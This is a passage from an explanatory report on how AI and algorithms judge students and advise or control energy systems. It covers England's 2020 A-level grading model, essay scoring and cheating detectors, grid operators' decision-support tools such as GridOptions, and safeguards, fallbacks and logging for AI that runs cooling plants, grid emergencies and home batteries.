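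The standards do less for students whom software has judged unfairly, because they cover only generative AI. They don't cover a conventional program that predicts who will drop out, and they wouldn't cover the algorithm behind England's best-known grading failure.

### The exam grades of 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the government in England cancelled that summer's exams, including the A-levels that decide most university places. For each subject, schools sent the exam boards the grade they thought each student would have achieved and a ranking of their students. Teachers were generous, as Ofqual, the exams regulator, had expected. Their grades would have given an A or A* to about 38% of entries, compared with about 25% the year before.

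Ofqual therefore used an algorithm to set the grades. It was a statistical model with a published formula, not a machine-learning system. For a large class, it worked roughly as follows:

1. Take the share of students at the school who got each grade in that subject over the previous three years.
2. Use national data to estimate what results this year's students and the earlier ones would be expected to get, given their exam results at 16.
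3. Adjust the school's past shares by the difference between the two estimates.
4. Hand out the resulting grades in order of the teachers' ranking.

For each grade, Ofqual's formula for step 3 was:

*predicted share = past share + r × (expected share this year − expected share in past years)*

Here *r* is the proportion of students whose earlier exam results were available. In an invented chemistry class of 20, at a school where nobody has had an A* in three years, this year's students did better at 16 than the earlier students. Based on national data, 5% of this year's students would be expected to get an A*, compared with 3% of the earlier students. If all the earlier results are available, the predicted share is 0 + 1 × (5% − 3%), or 2%. Two per cent of 20 students is less than half a student, so the best chemist in the class would most likely get an A, however good their work was.

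The same thing happened at the bottom. If 5% of the school's earlier students had failed and the adjustment was zero, the model would fail one student in the class of 20. The student whom teachers had ranked last could fail even if the teachers had expected a C.

The model was unreliable for small classes, so classes of about five students or fewer kept their teachers' grades, and classes of up to about 15 got a mixture of their teachers' grades and the model's. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

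Students received their A-level grades on 13 August. The model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade. Students who thought their grade was wrong had almost no way to challenge it. Only the school could appeal, on grounds such as a data error or evidence that its past results were a poor guide to that year's class. A student's own essays and test papers were not grounds for appeal, because the model had not used them.

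The government had promised two days earlier that students could use practice exam results in appeals. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them the same day. On 17 August, after protests, the government and Ofqual dropped the model and gave students their teachers' grade wherever it was higher.

Universities had been filling places during the four days it took to overturn the grades. About 15,000 students who had been rejected by their first choice now had the grades for it, according to UCAS, the university admissions service. The government lifted its limits on student numbers, but some courses were already full. Although the reversal was fast for a national policy, it came too late for some students, who had to wait a year.

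A better appeals process would have let each student submit evidence of their own work and kept their university place open until someone had reviewed it. That would have been a huge job, since the model had lowered hundreds of thousands of grades. Ofqual could have found this out before results day by asking how many appeals it could handle. The model was much better than teachers at keeping national results close to those of earlier years, but that did not help a student who needed a particular grade that week.

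### Essays, forecasts and flags

Software now judges students in several other ways, and the European Union classes much of it as high-risk. The arrangements for correcting errors vary between schools and exam boards, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| | Essay score | Dropout prediction | Cheating flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews it | A human marker, for some essays | The teacher or counsellor who receives it | Exam staff or a misconduct panel |
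| What the student sees | A score, often without reasons | Often nothing | An accusation, sometimes with a recording or a percentage |
| When a correction has to arrive | Before a school or university uses the score | Before the school changes how it treats the student | Before the school withholds a result or imposes a penalty |

Testing companies have used automated essay scoring for decades. On the GRE, an American test for entry to graduate school, a person and a program both score each essay, and a second person scores it if the two scores differ too much. Texas went further in 2024, when a computer began scoring most written answers in its state school tests. People rescored about a quarter of the answers, including those the program scored with low confidence, according to *The Texas Tribune*. In England, Ofqual doesn't allow AI to be the only marker in the qualifications it regulates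 (Ofqual, 2024).

Sending uncertain cases to a person works only if the program reports low confidence when it is wrong, and it may instead score a whole group wrongly with high confidence. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) compared human and machine scores on two large American tests and found them similar for most groups, but the program gave higher scores than people did to essays from China. The testing company has to look for such patterns. Students need a human rescore before the score goes to a university, without a fee that puts families off.

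Teachers may also find it harder than expected to check a machine's marking. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading in psychology or computer science. Each had 20 minutes to check AI marks on two exercises with 41 answers apiece, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything, then realised they couldn't finish. They described the work as frustrating, and some felt useless.

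When deciding which answers to check, several participants wanted to look at extreme cases, such as full marks or zero. One had concentrated on answers with full marks and felt bad about taking points away. Another looked for students who would fail because of an AI error, and found the job more satisfying. A teacher who checks only failing papers protects the students most at risk but misses any undeserved high marks, which can keep another student from getting a place when places are limited.

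The groups also designed screens for the task, including one with a button to change a grade but none to accept it, so that the checker wouldn't feel obliged to go through every answer. Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the participants caught, so they can't say whether such a screen improves grades. A school could find out by planting wrong marks, much as a hospital can test radiologists with old mammograms.

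A dropout prediction seems less serious than a grade because it is meant to get help to a student. Since the early 2010s, Wisconsin has used a system that draws on data such as attendance, test scores and discipline records to predict whether middle-school students will graduate on time. Feathers (2023) reported in *The Markup* that nearly three quarters of the system's predictions that a student wouldn't graduate on time were wrong, and that false alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic students. Perdomo and colleagues (2023) found that the system ranked students by risk quite accurately, but found no evidence that it had raised graduation rates.

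When a system wrongly predicts that a student will struggle, the harm depends on what the school does next. If a counsellor offers the student a weekly maths session, the worst outcome is probably some wasted time. If teachers quietly expect less, or steer the student away from advanced courses, their response could help make the prediction true. The student would be unlikely to appeal a prediction they had never heard of. Schools should therefore tell families when a prediction influences a decision about a student's courses, and let them correct the data. Teachers also need to be free to help students the system has not flagged.

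### Accusations of cheating

A cheating flag can do harm before anyone checks whether it is right. Monitoring software records students during online exams and flags behaviour such as looking away from the screen. When California held its bar exam for lawyers online in October 2020, the software flagged more than a third of nearly 9,000 candidates. Human reviewers cleared most of them. This is a good argument for human review, although reviewers may rush when they have about 3,000 recordings to watch.

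Other software estimates whether AI wrote an essay. If 50 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, and the software flagged 80% of those and 1% of the rest, it would flag 40 AI-written essays and nine or ten others, so about one in five accused students would be innocent. Real error rates can be far higher for some students. Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English writers, and on average the detectors wrongly attributed more than half of them to AI. Both the detectors and the models they are meant to detect have changed since then.

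A student can dispute a video recording by explaining that they looked away because a dog barked. A statement that an essay is "84% AI" is much harder to dispute because it doesn't point to anything the student did. The student can only offer other evidence, such as drafts, notes or a conversation about the essay with someone who knows the subject. A fair process would give the student the full report and enough time to find that evidence, and would require the university to have some evidence besides the software's score.

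The timing of a penalty matters as much as the evidence for it. ABC News (2025) reported on a nursing student at the Australian Catholic University who waited about six months for the university to clear her of using AI. During that time, her transcript showed her results as withheld while she applied for graduate jobs. The university has since stopped using the AI detector. A panel that needs six months could let the mark stand until it decides, then change it if it finds that the student cheated.

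## What do grid operators need from AI that advises them?

Grid operators need AI advice that they can check, compare with other options and reject in time to do something else. Their companies also need records of what the AI based its advice on. This AI only forecasts or recommends, and a person decides whether to open a switch or ask a power station for more electricity.

### Inside a control room

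A control room keeps the supply of electricity equal to demand at every moment. If supply falls short, the frequency of the current drops, and if it drops too far, automatic relays disconnect customers. The control room also has to follow what engineers call the N-1 rule, which requires every line and transformer to stay within its limits even if one component fails.

Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 MW. Together they could carry 200 MW, but if one failed, the other would have to carry everything, so the operator keeps the total to 100 MW. Operators sometimes exceed this limit by up to 20% for a while, according to *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis that draws on visits to a control room of TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator. Here, they would let the lines carry a total of 120 MW and accept that a failure would overload the remaining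 line.

When a line is overloaded, the cheapest remedy is usually to change the connections inside a substation so that some of the power takes another route. Operators can also use redispatch, in which they pay a producer on one side of the bottleneck to generate less while another generates more on the other side. Redispatch is slower because the operator has to contact the companies and wait for them. Congestion cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026). Much of the country's wind power is in the north and offshore, while the biggest consumers are in the west and south, so the lines between them are often congested.

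New loads add to grid congestion. TenneT expects Dutch electricity demand to grow by more than half from its 2022 level, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), yet grid companies still rarely relieve congestion by switching the grid to a different layout, because good layouts are hard to find. A test grid in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) has a theoretical maximum of 2^532 layouts, a number with 161 digits. Most would be useless, but no operator could search through them to find the good ones.

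### When the forecast is wrong

Grid operators plan hours ahead, using forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, machine learning can make these forecasts more accurate by combining past records with weather, consumer behaviour and live measurements. Forecasts can still be wrong, and operators can't change the weather, so they mostly have to prepare for errors.

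In an invented example, an operator expects demand of 10,000 MW at 6 p.m. and the AI forecasts 3,000 MW of wind power. The operator schedules the other 7,000 MW from power stations and holds 500 MW in reserve. If the wind delivers only 2,400 MW, the grid is 600 MW short and the reserve doesn't cover it. The operator would have been better prepared with a range or a second forecast:

| What the AI provides | What the operator arranges | If the wind delivers 2,400 MW |
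|---|---|---|
| A forecast of 3,000 MW | 7,000 MW from power stations, 500 MW in reserve | 100 MW short |
| The same forecast, with a range of 2,300 to 3,600 MW | 7,000 MW from power stations, 700 MW in reserve | 100 MW of reserve left |
| The same forecast, and a second one of 2,500 MW | 7,250 MW from power stations, 500 MW in reserve | 150 MW of reserve left |

In the last row, the operator plans for 2,750 MW of wind, halfway between the two forecasts. Both precautions cost money. If the wind delivers 3,000 MW, the operator has paid for 200 MW of extra reserve or has to turn power stations down by 250 MW. A real control room would need more reserve in every case, because a power station might also break down that evening.

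A range helps only if it reflects the actual uncertainty, which the company can check against past results. If the range should contain the true figure 90% of the time, with misses equally likely on either side, wind power should fall below the range in about 5 hours out of 100. If it falls below in 12, the range is too narrow and the operator should hold more reserve until the developer corrects it. A second forecast should use different data as well as a different model, since two models that rely on the same weather forecast will both miss a storm that the forecast leaves out.

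Reserves and ranges help much less with a forecast error in one particular place. While Koster was watching, the load on one connection in the Dutch grid rose to 110%, although the forecast had shown no congestion there. The senior operator began preparing a backup plan. At 120%, the operator worked out two ways to reroute the power and tested both in a simulation, but neither was enough, and redispatch would have taken too long. The operator then isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but left the section with less protection against another failure. This gave the operator enough time to arrange redispatch with two producers.

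The cause was a plant that had declared an output of 0 MW but was producing 70 MW. A range around the wind forecast wouldn't have revealed this. The operator had to compare the plant's declaration with its live output by hand while also dealing with the overload. Koster suggests that AI could run such comparisons continuously. The existing forecasts ran only every one to three hours and didn't explain why a problem would occur, so operators spent a lot of effort checking them against other systems.

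### Several plans instead of one

TenneT has deployed GridOptions, which recommends switching actions to relieve congestion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. The paper is part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic.

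The first version of GridOptions covers part of the Dutch 110 kV grid, with nine substations that operators can reconfigure. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how it produces plans for the following day:

1. The software takes the power forecasts and makes a quick, approximate calculation of the load on each line for every layout it considers. It does this with all components working and again with components failing one at a time.
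2. It keeps layouts that stay within the limits, preferring those that would work for many hours in a row.
3. It combines layouts into plans for the whole day. Some plans keep the loads lowest, while others need less switching or split fewer substations.
4. It selects about 20 to 30 plans that use different substations or do well on different measures.
5. It recalculates those plans with the more exact simulator that the control room already uses, and displays the results.

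This is mostly a systematic search, and the developers mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up. The operator sees a table of plans and can open any of them to check the load on each line in a given hour. A simplified version, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Plan | Highest load if one component fails | Times the operator has to switch | Substations split |
|---|---|---|---|
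| Leave everything connected | 115% | 0 | 0 |
| Split one substation all day | 103% | 1 | 1 |
| Split two substations in the morning | 97% | 1 | 2 |
| Change three substations during the day | 93% | 4 | 3 |

A person carries out whichever plan the operator chooses. Most operators would probably choose the third, which keeps the grid within its limits with little work. An operator who distrusts the solar forecast might prefer the fourth for its wider margin. If a crew is repairing a switch at one of the substations, the operator may know about it before the software has that information, and could choose the second plan and arrange some redispatch.

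Leyli-abadi and colleagues call this approach "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. They argue that this makes people less likely either to follow the software blindly or to ignore it. This is plausible, since a busy operator shown one recommendation can simply agree to it. But operators shown a table of options can also get used to taking whatever is in the top row.

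Offering more plans also takes more of the operator's attention. Viebahn and colleagues worried that a new set every day would overload operators, who must understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. The full calculation was also too slow. TenneT therefore began with a shortlist, to be updated about once a month after discussing new plans with operators. The software still calculates how each listed plan would perform the next day. Operators get plans they know well, but on an unusual day the best plan may not be on the list.

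Operators can also influence what such software proposes. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed operators various grid layouts and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" The researchers, from TenneT, the grid company Elia and a German research centre, turned the answers into rules for the software, so an operator who rejects a layout for a good reason doesn't have to reject it again.

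### Do operators make better decisions with it?

In TenneT's first use of GridOptions, fairly simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10–20%. That would bring a line loaded at 115% down to between 92% and about 104%, so some lines would still need another remedy. The plans also did better than the ones operators often considered themselves. On one day, switching two substations in the morning would have prevented nearly all the overloads.

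These figures describe how good the plans were. Viebahn and colleagues don't report a trial that compared operators' decisions with and without the tool. Operators helped design the screens, which probably made the plans easier to understand, but how often operators would notice a bad plan is unclear. TenneT could find out by putting flawed plans, such as one that relies on a plant's false declaration, into a training simulator.

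Koster found that operators compared the tool's suggestions with their own judgement but couldn't use it to test their own ideas. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also want operators to be able to enter a plan and compare it with the recommended ones. They add that GridOptions still needs to show how uncertain its results are. A plan that loads a line to 97% looks safe, but if the real load is 5% higher than calculated, the line will be at about 102%.

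Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe three ways to divide the work: the AI advises and the operator acts, both can act, or the AI acts while the operator coordinates its work. They think GridOptions should prove reliable, robust and explainable as an adviser before anyone tries the other two.

Good advice for one control room can also cause problems for neighbouring ones, because their grids are connected. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which researchers gradually gave AI to more of the operators on a grid. The grid's overall performance began to decline. Operators with AI had many more options and acted in ways that those without it didn't expect and struggled to respond to. Real operators can talk to each other, so a control room that plans an unusual layout should tell its neighbours before switching to it.

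### Warning while there is still time

An AI assistant could also manage congestion as it develops and leave only the hard cases to the operator. The operator might then learn about a hard case too late to understand it. Marot and colleagues (2022) propose that the assistant send an alarm in advance whenever it has little confidence in its own actions, so that the operator can study the situation before having to take over.

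Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions in which software runs a simulated grid, has tested whether the software can also send relevant alarms. Each alarm used up part of a limited budget that represented the operator's attention, so an entrant couldn't do well by sounding the alarm all the time. No human operator had to take over, so the results can't show how much warning a person would need.

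A system based on AlphaZero, a method that DeepMind developed for board games, won the 2022 competition. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* also presents a demonstration assistant for human operators. When the simulated grid enters an unsafe state, the assistant searches for switching actions that would help and ranks the best ones. The operator can simulate the effect of each before choosing. But the search starts only after the grid becomes unsafe, so the assistant doesn't provide the early warning that Marot and colleagues want.

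*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* reports that AI that learns grid switching by trial and error often learns to do nothing, because the normal layout is usually good enough. If the layout needs changing on five days out of 100, an assistant that always recommends leaving it alone will be right 95% of the time but wrong on every day that needs a change. A company testing an assistant should therefore include many difficult days.

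A low-confidence alarm might not have helped in the case Koster observed, because software that treated the plant's declaration of 0 MW as correct would have had no basis for reporting low confidence. The operator learned of the overload from the measured load, and an alarm confirmed how serious it was. Control rooms need to keep those ordinary alarms, which should work even when the AI doesn't.

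### Who is responsible for the decision?

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees mandatory reliability standards for the grid, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in 2024. It treats AI as support for system operators, who remain responsible for decisions. That is a sensible starting point if operators have the time and information to disagree with the AI. Otherwise, they may take the blame for failures they had no real control over, a position Koster calls a "moral crumple zone", using a term from earlier research.

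The law is less settled. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) raises the question of whether a power company would face the same penalties for an AI-driven decision that breaks a reliability standard as for one made by a person. NERC's security standards already require companies to control access and changes to software connected to important grid systems. Changes may be difficult to control if the developer updates a model often.

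As of August 2026, no state utility commission in the United States had specifically addressed AI in utility operations, though Arizona's had started asking utilities how they used it. In September, New York regulators examined utilities' use of AI and warned that it creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

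The industry is also working on a common way to assess these systems. In 2026 EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, launched an initiative called SAFERai.power with more than 25 founding members, including utilities, NERC, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to the trade magazine T&D World, it will produce three things:

- A risk framework that covers ways AI can fail, levels of autonomy, guardrails and tiers of use.
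- Templates in which AI suppliers and utilities document a system's risks.
- An open-source toolkit for assessing a system, with different evaluations for different uses.

The announcement doesn't define the levels or tiers. Autonomy alone would be a poor basis for the tiers. A tool that suggests which transformer to inspect next month and one that suggests how to relieve an overload within ten minutes both leave the decision to a person, but the second leaves far less time to check the advice.

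### Why logs are part of control

Many utilities may be unable to investigate an AI system's mistakes. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) reports one expert's view that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's assessment, not a survey result. But Wilden also reports that AI outputs that utilities can't audit are limiting wider use.

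A log helps operators during daily work as well as in later investigations. An operator who starts a shift at 6 a.m. may take over a switching plan that a colleague chose the evening before, and the wind forecast behind it may have changed overnight. If the log shows which forecast the plan used, the operator can test the plan against the new forecast and, if necessary, replace it before the lines reach capacity. Without that information, the operator has to trust the plan or start again.

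After an error, the log helps the company decide what to fix. Suppose TenneT had saved the forecast, the plants' declarations and the software version from the day of the overload. An engineer could run the same version again, replacing the plant's declared 0 MW with the actual 70 MW. If the software now predicted the overload, the model was probably working and the company would need better data from the plant. If it still predicted no overload, the company would need to look for a fault in the model and might have to stop using it. Without those records, an engineer could retrain a good model while the bad data kept coming in.

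This test requires the exact inputs and the old version of the software, and a company can easily lose these if it saves only the final recommendation. If an AI system reads documents, such as maintenance reports, the log should also record which documents it used and which edition of each.

The log should include each plan that operators rejected, with a short reason. If operators rejected 30 plans in a month and 20 of those relied on a switch that nobody could operate remotely, one new rule would stop the software from proposing plans that rely on that switch. Operators are more likely to record a reason if they can choose it from a short list, especially during an emergency. They can add details once the grid is stable.

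Detailed logs also create a security risk, because they show where a grid is weak and how its operators respond. TenneT didn't allow Koster to take photographs in the control room or reveal its location, and an attacker could learn far more from a year of logs. Utilities therefore need to restrict who can read the logs. They should also store the logs where neither the AI nor an attacker who has broken into it can change them.

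## When can AI run energy equipment without asking first?

AI can run energy equipment without asking first if engineers can write down the physical limits, something other than the AI enforces them, and conventional software can take over safely. Cooling systems in large buildings often meet these conditions. They are harder to meet in a grid emergency, when people are too slow to help, and with home batteries, where the same error can affect many units at once. In nuclear plants, even a very rare failure may be unacceptable.

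### One control cycle

A large building's cooling plant chills water and pumps it to wherever the air needs cooling. Conventional software uses fixed rules to decide how cold to make the water and how many chillers, pumps and cooling towers to run. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe an AI system from DeepMind and Google that chose these settings at two sites, in partnership with the equipment company Trane. The AI used reinforcement learning, which means that it learned from the results of its own actions. Every five minutes it went through roughly these steps:

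1. The AI received the latest measurements, such as temperatures, water flow and which machines were on.
2. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, leaving out any that broke one of 59 limits on the settings themselves.
3. Ten neural networks predicted how much energy each combination would use and what it would do to 24 measurements, such as the water temperature. The more the networks disagreed, the wider the safety margin.
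4. The AI discarded combinations that it predicted would break a limit. It usually chose the one with the lowest energy use from the rest, but about one time in 20 it tried a promising option it was less sure about.
5. The building's own management system ran separate safety checks and could change the settings before passing them to the equipment.
6. If the AI found no acceptable combination, or broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, the conventional software took over.

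Only the fifth step is an independent check before the equipment acts. The AI's own filter depends on its predictions, so it fails when they are wrong. Suppose the water must stay below 10 °C, and the AI wrongly predicts that it will stay at 9 °C with one pump turned off. The building's system may allow the shutdown, since running one fewer pump is normally safe. The mistake appears only when the water reaches 10.5 °C, so the building also needs to measure the temperature afterwards and be able to trigger the fallback if it is too high.

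The limits were difficult to write because facility managers had never had to list every rule in advance, though they could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable. Some of their rules also contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted settings. The engineers left the number of running chillers to fixed rules because a chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, and the AI's predictions covered only 15 minutes.

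How well a limit works also depends on the sensor it uses. In some cases, a chiller's thermometer read about 1 °C higher than the one in the main pipe, and the AI learned to compensate by setting a higher water temperature. If a technician then corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would make the water about 1 °C too warm until the AI adapted. This error would show up in a check of the main pipe's temperature but not in a check of the setting, which wouldn't have changed.

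### Google's data centres

Google's data centres were the first well-known place where AI took over running energy equipment. In 2016 DeepMind announced that its AI had cut Google's data-centre cooling bill by 40%. The AI only made recommendations then, and managers decided whether to follow them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

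The operators learned from the AI's recommendations, for instance that spreading the cooling over more machines could save energy. But they found that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

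The AI ran in the cloud and sent instructions to each data centre every five minutes. Each instruction had to pass two sets of limits, one that the operators had given the AI and one in the local control system, which would still apply if the cloud software had a fault. The AI also discarded low-confidence actions, and Google monitored whether it stayed within its limits.

Most of the other safeguards dealt with ending AI control. Operators could end it at any time, and their commands overrode the AI's. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system automatically went to a neutral state, and on-site rules of the kind the industry already used then ran the cooling. Google made these transfers gradual, which matters because the AI and the rules may use very different settings. If the AI is running four pumps slowly and the rules require two at full speed, an abrupt change could disturb the water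 flow just when something else has gone wrong.

Switching back to AI control can also need a safeguard. At the sites that Luo and colleagues describe, the AI could send settings only after Trane had flipped a switch to accept them. If anyone turned the AI off by hand, Trane had to flip the switch again. This prevents the AI from restarting itself after someone has stopped it for a good reason.

When Google's AI began controlling cooling directly, the system was 12% more efficient than in the past, and about nine months later it was around 30% more efficient. Google had restricted the AI to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. This may be partly why the figure was below the earlier 40%, though the two aren't directly comparable. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers criticised the 40% claim for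 lacking peer review and reproducibility. A comparison with past performance can't separate the AI's effect from that of other changes, such as cleaner equipment.

### Results from other buildings

Luo and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which the AI and Trane's conventional software controlled the cooling on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand, and ignored the first two hours after each handover. Under the AI, cooling used 9% less energy at a university and 13% less in a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these were two experiments rather than a broad rollout.

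Savings don't always require reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from its own actions. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the building to plan ahead, then updates the plan after each new measurement. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of both methods on a home heat pump. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers on field tests of the two methods and rates only 29% of the tests as reliable.

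| Test | Method | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, university | Reinforcement learning | 9% of energy |
| Luo and colleagues, mixed-use complex | Reinforcement learning | 13% of energy |
| Mulayim and colleagues, home | Reinforcement learning | 20.9% of energy (95% confidence interval 2.6–38.3%) |
| Mulayim and colleagues, home | Model predictive control | 18.1% of energy (4.4–30.9%) |
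| Khabbazi and colleagues, reliable commercial tests | Either | 13% of costs on average |
| Khabbazi and colleagues, reliable home tests | Either | 16% of costs on average |

The home test doesn't show that either method saves more, because the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning would take about a third less engineering work in another house, but they had trouble starting it safely. A controller that learns by trial and error may make its worst decisions in its first week, while people are living in the house.

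One way to start safely is shadow mode, in which the AI calculates what it would do while the existing system keeps controlling the equipment. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, have run AI this way on 104 cooling units in a hotel since September 2026. They haven't yet established whether it saves energy, and shadow mode can't show this because none of the AI's decisions reach the valves.

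When the hotel's AI takes over, it will be able to move a valve by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, and nothing it learns can change that limit. It would therefore need 50 minutes to open a closed valve completely. The limit protects guests from a sudden mistake, but it also slows the AI's response if a conference room fills up and gets hot. The fallback might need permission to move valves faster.

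The hotel project also shows why operators need to know which system is controlling each unit. In testing, 78 of the 104 units reported that AI control was active even though the AI was sending them no commands. An operator dealing with an overheated room could have spent an hour looking for a fault in the wrong software.

### What the security agencies advise

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published guidance on AI in operational technology. The term covers the computers that monitor and run physical equipment, from power stations to the heating in an office block. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary, and makes people responsible for functional safety, meaning the prevention of physical harm. Its main advice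 on control is:

- Make sure that every process using AI can return to conventional automation or manual operation, and decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before this happens.
- Limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can grow before operators notice it.
- Require suppliers to say when operators can turn off AI features in their equipment, and leave that choice to the operator.
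- Train staff to work without the AI and to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor.
- Plan for how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails.

The agencies are especially wary of large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also prefer that data flow out of the control network without the AI having a permanent connection back in. That suits an AI that predicts when a generator will need repair, but one that sets valves every five minutes has to send commands in, so the local system must restrict what those commands can do.

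The advice on fallback is easier to follow than the advice on keeping people in the loop. A cooling operator may have several minutes to respond to a rising temperature, and can reasonably supervise the AI without approving each setting. CISA allows for this by suggesting safety thresholds and separate sensors that bring in a person when needed, but in a grid emergency that person would be too late to act.

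### When the grid has seconds

A short circuit on a hot afternoon can lower the voltage so much that air conditioner motors stall. A stalled motor draws much more current than a running one, which keeps the voltage low and can stall other motors. Disconnecting some customers can stop this, but it may have to happen within a second or two. Relays already do this, each cutting off a preset group of customers if the local voltage stays too low.

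Disconnecting the wrong equipment can make a grid emergency worse. In the blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the voltage rose too high and power plants disconnected to avoid damage. Losing those plants pushed the voltage higher still, so more plants disconnected, according to the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E (2025). Each plant's protection may have followed its own settings correctly while the grid collapsed. An emergency controller therefore needs to account for how each disconnection affects the rest of the grid, and it is hard to write fixed rules that do this for every possible fault.

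Reinforcement learning might help because a system can be trained on thousands of simulated faults. Huang and colleagues (2020) trained one to decide where to disconnect customers, and how many, to bring the voltage back to 95% of normal within 1.5 seconds of a fault. It performed well in simulations of a small standard test grid, and the same group later extended the approach to a larger one. No grid company appears to have reported letting such a system disconnect real customers.

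Moving from simulation to a real grid is a large step because a simulation may misrepresent how many air conditioners will stall. If it underestimates the number, the AI will learn to disconnect too few customers. Grid companies could first run the AI in shadow mode, but serious faults are rare, so it might take years to encounter more than a handful.

*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists the ability to take manual control among the things a new tool needs before operators will accept it. An emergency that lasts 1.5 seconds is too short for operators to step in, so they have to exercise control beforehand, for instance by deciding each morning whether to switch the AI on and how much it may disconnect.

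The existing relays could remain as the fallback, but the company would have to coordinate them with the AI. Suppose the grid needs to shed 300 MW of demand. If the AI sheds it and the relays then shed another 300 MW because the voltage hasn't recovered yet, the second cut disconnects customers unnecessarily and may push the voltage too high.

### Thousands of devices at once

One home battery that discharges at the wrong time does little harm, perhaps costing its owner a few cents. But 100,000 batteries that each deliver 5 kW supply 500 MW, as much as a fairly large power station. If a faulty command switched them all from charging at 5 kW to discharging at 5 kW, the grid would have to absorb a sudden change of 1,000 MW.

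Limits inside each battery can stop it from overheating or running flat, even if the supplier's server sends a bad command. They don't prevent a sudden change in the combined output of all 100,000 batteries, because each one is still within its own 5 kW limit. The company that controls the batteries also needs a limit on how fast that change can happen.

Germany discovered a similar problem with rooftop solar panels, though no AI was involved. The frequency of the European grid is normally 50 Hz and rises when there is too much power. German rules had required many solar systems to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was harmless while solar power was rare, but by about 2010 the systems with this setting produced far more than the 3,000 MW that Europe kept in reserve for sudden losses. A brief surplus could have disconnected them all at once and caused a severe shortage. From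 2012, Germany had hundreds of thousands of systems adjusted to disconnect at different frequencies.

Spreading actions out over time works similarly. Since 2022, Great Britain has required new home and workplace car chargers to wait a random time, up to ten minutes by default, before a scheduled start or stop. Drivers can cancel the delay. If 100,000 batteries switched from charging to discharging over ten minutes, the 1,000 MW swing would average 100 MW a minute, which gives power stations time to adjust.

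Companies also need to stagger software updates, because a random delay doesn't help if every battery has the same fault. A company might update 1,000 of its 100,000 batteries, watch them for a week and then continue. The worst sudden swing from a faulty update would then be 10 MW instead of 1,000 MW. The first 1,000 should be in different neighbourhoods, since even a few dozen batteries could overload the equipment on one street. When an update fixes a security flaw, staggering leaves the remaining batteries vulnerable for longer, so the company may have to shorten the wait to a day or even a few hours.

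Local measurements can catch errors that a central system misses. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group of equipment suppliers and other specialists, describes a fictional operator who uses a machine-learning forecast to set how much power a car-charging station may draw. The forecast is wrong, the cars draw too much and the local power line disconnects. The charging software has no link to live measurements from the line. With those measurements, it could have slowed the charging when the line approached its limit, regardless of the forecast.

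### Who may override a thermostat?

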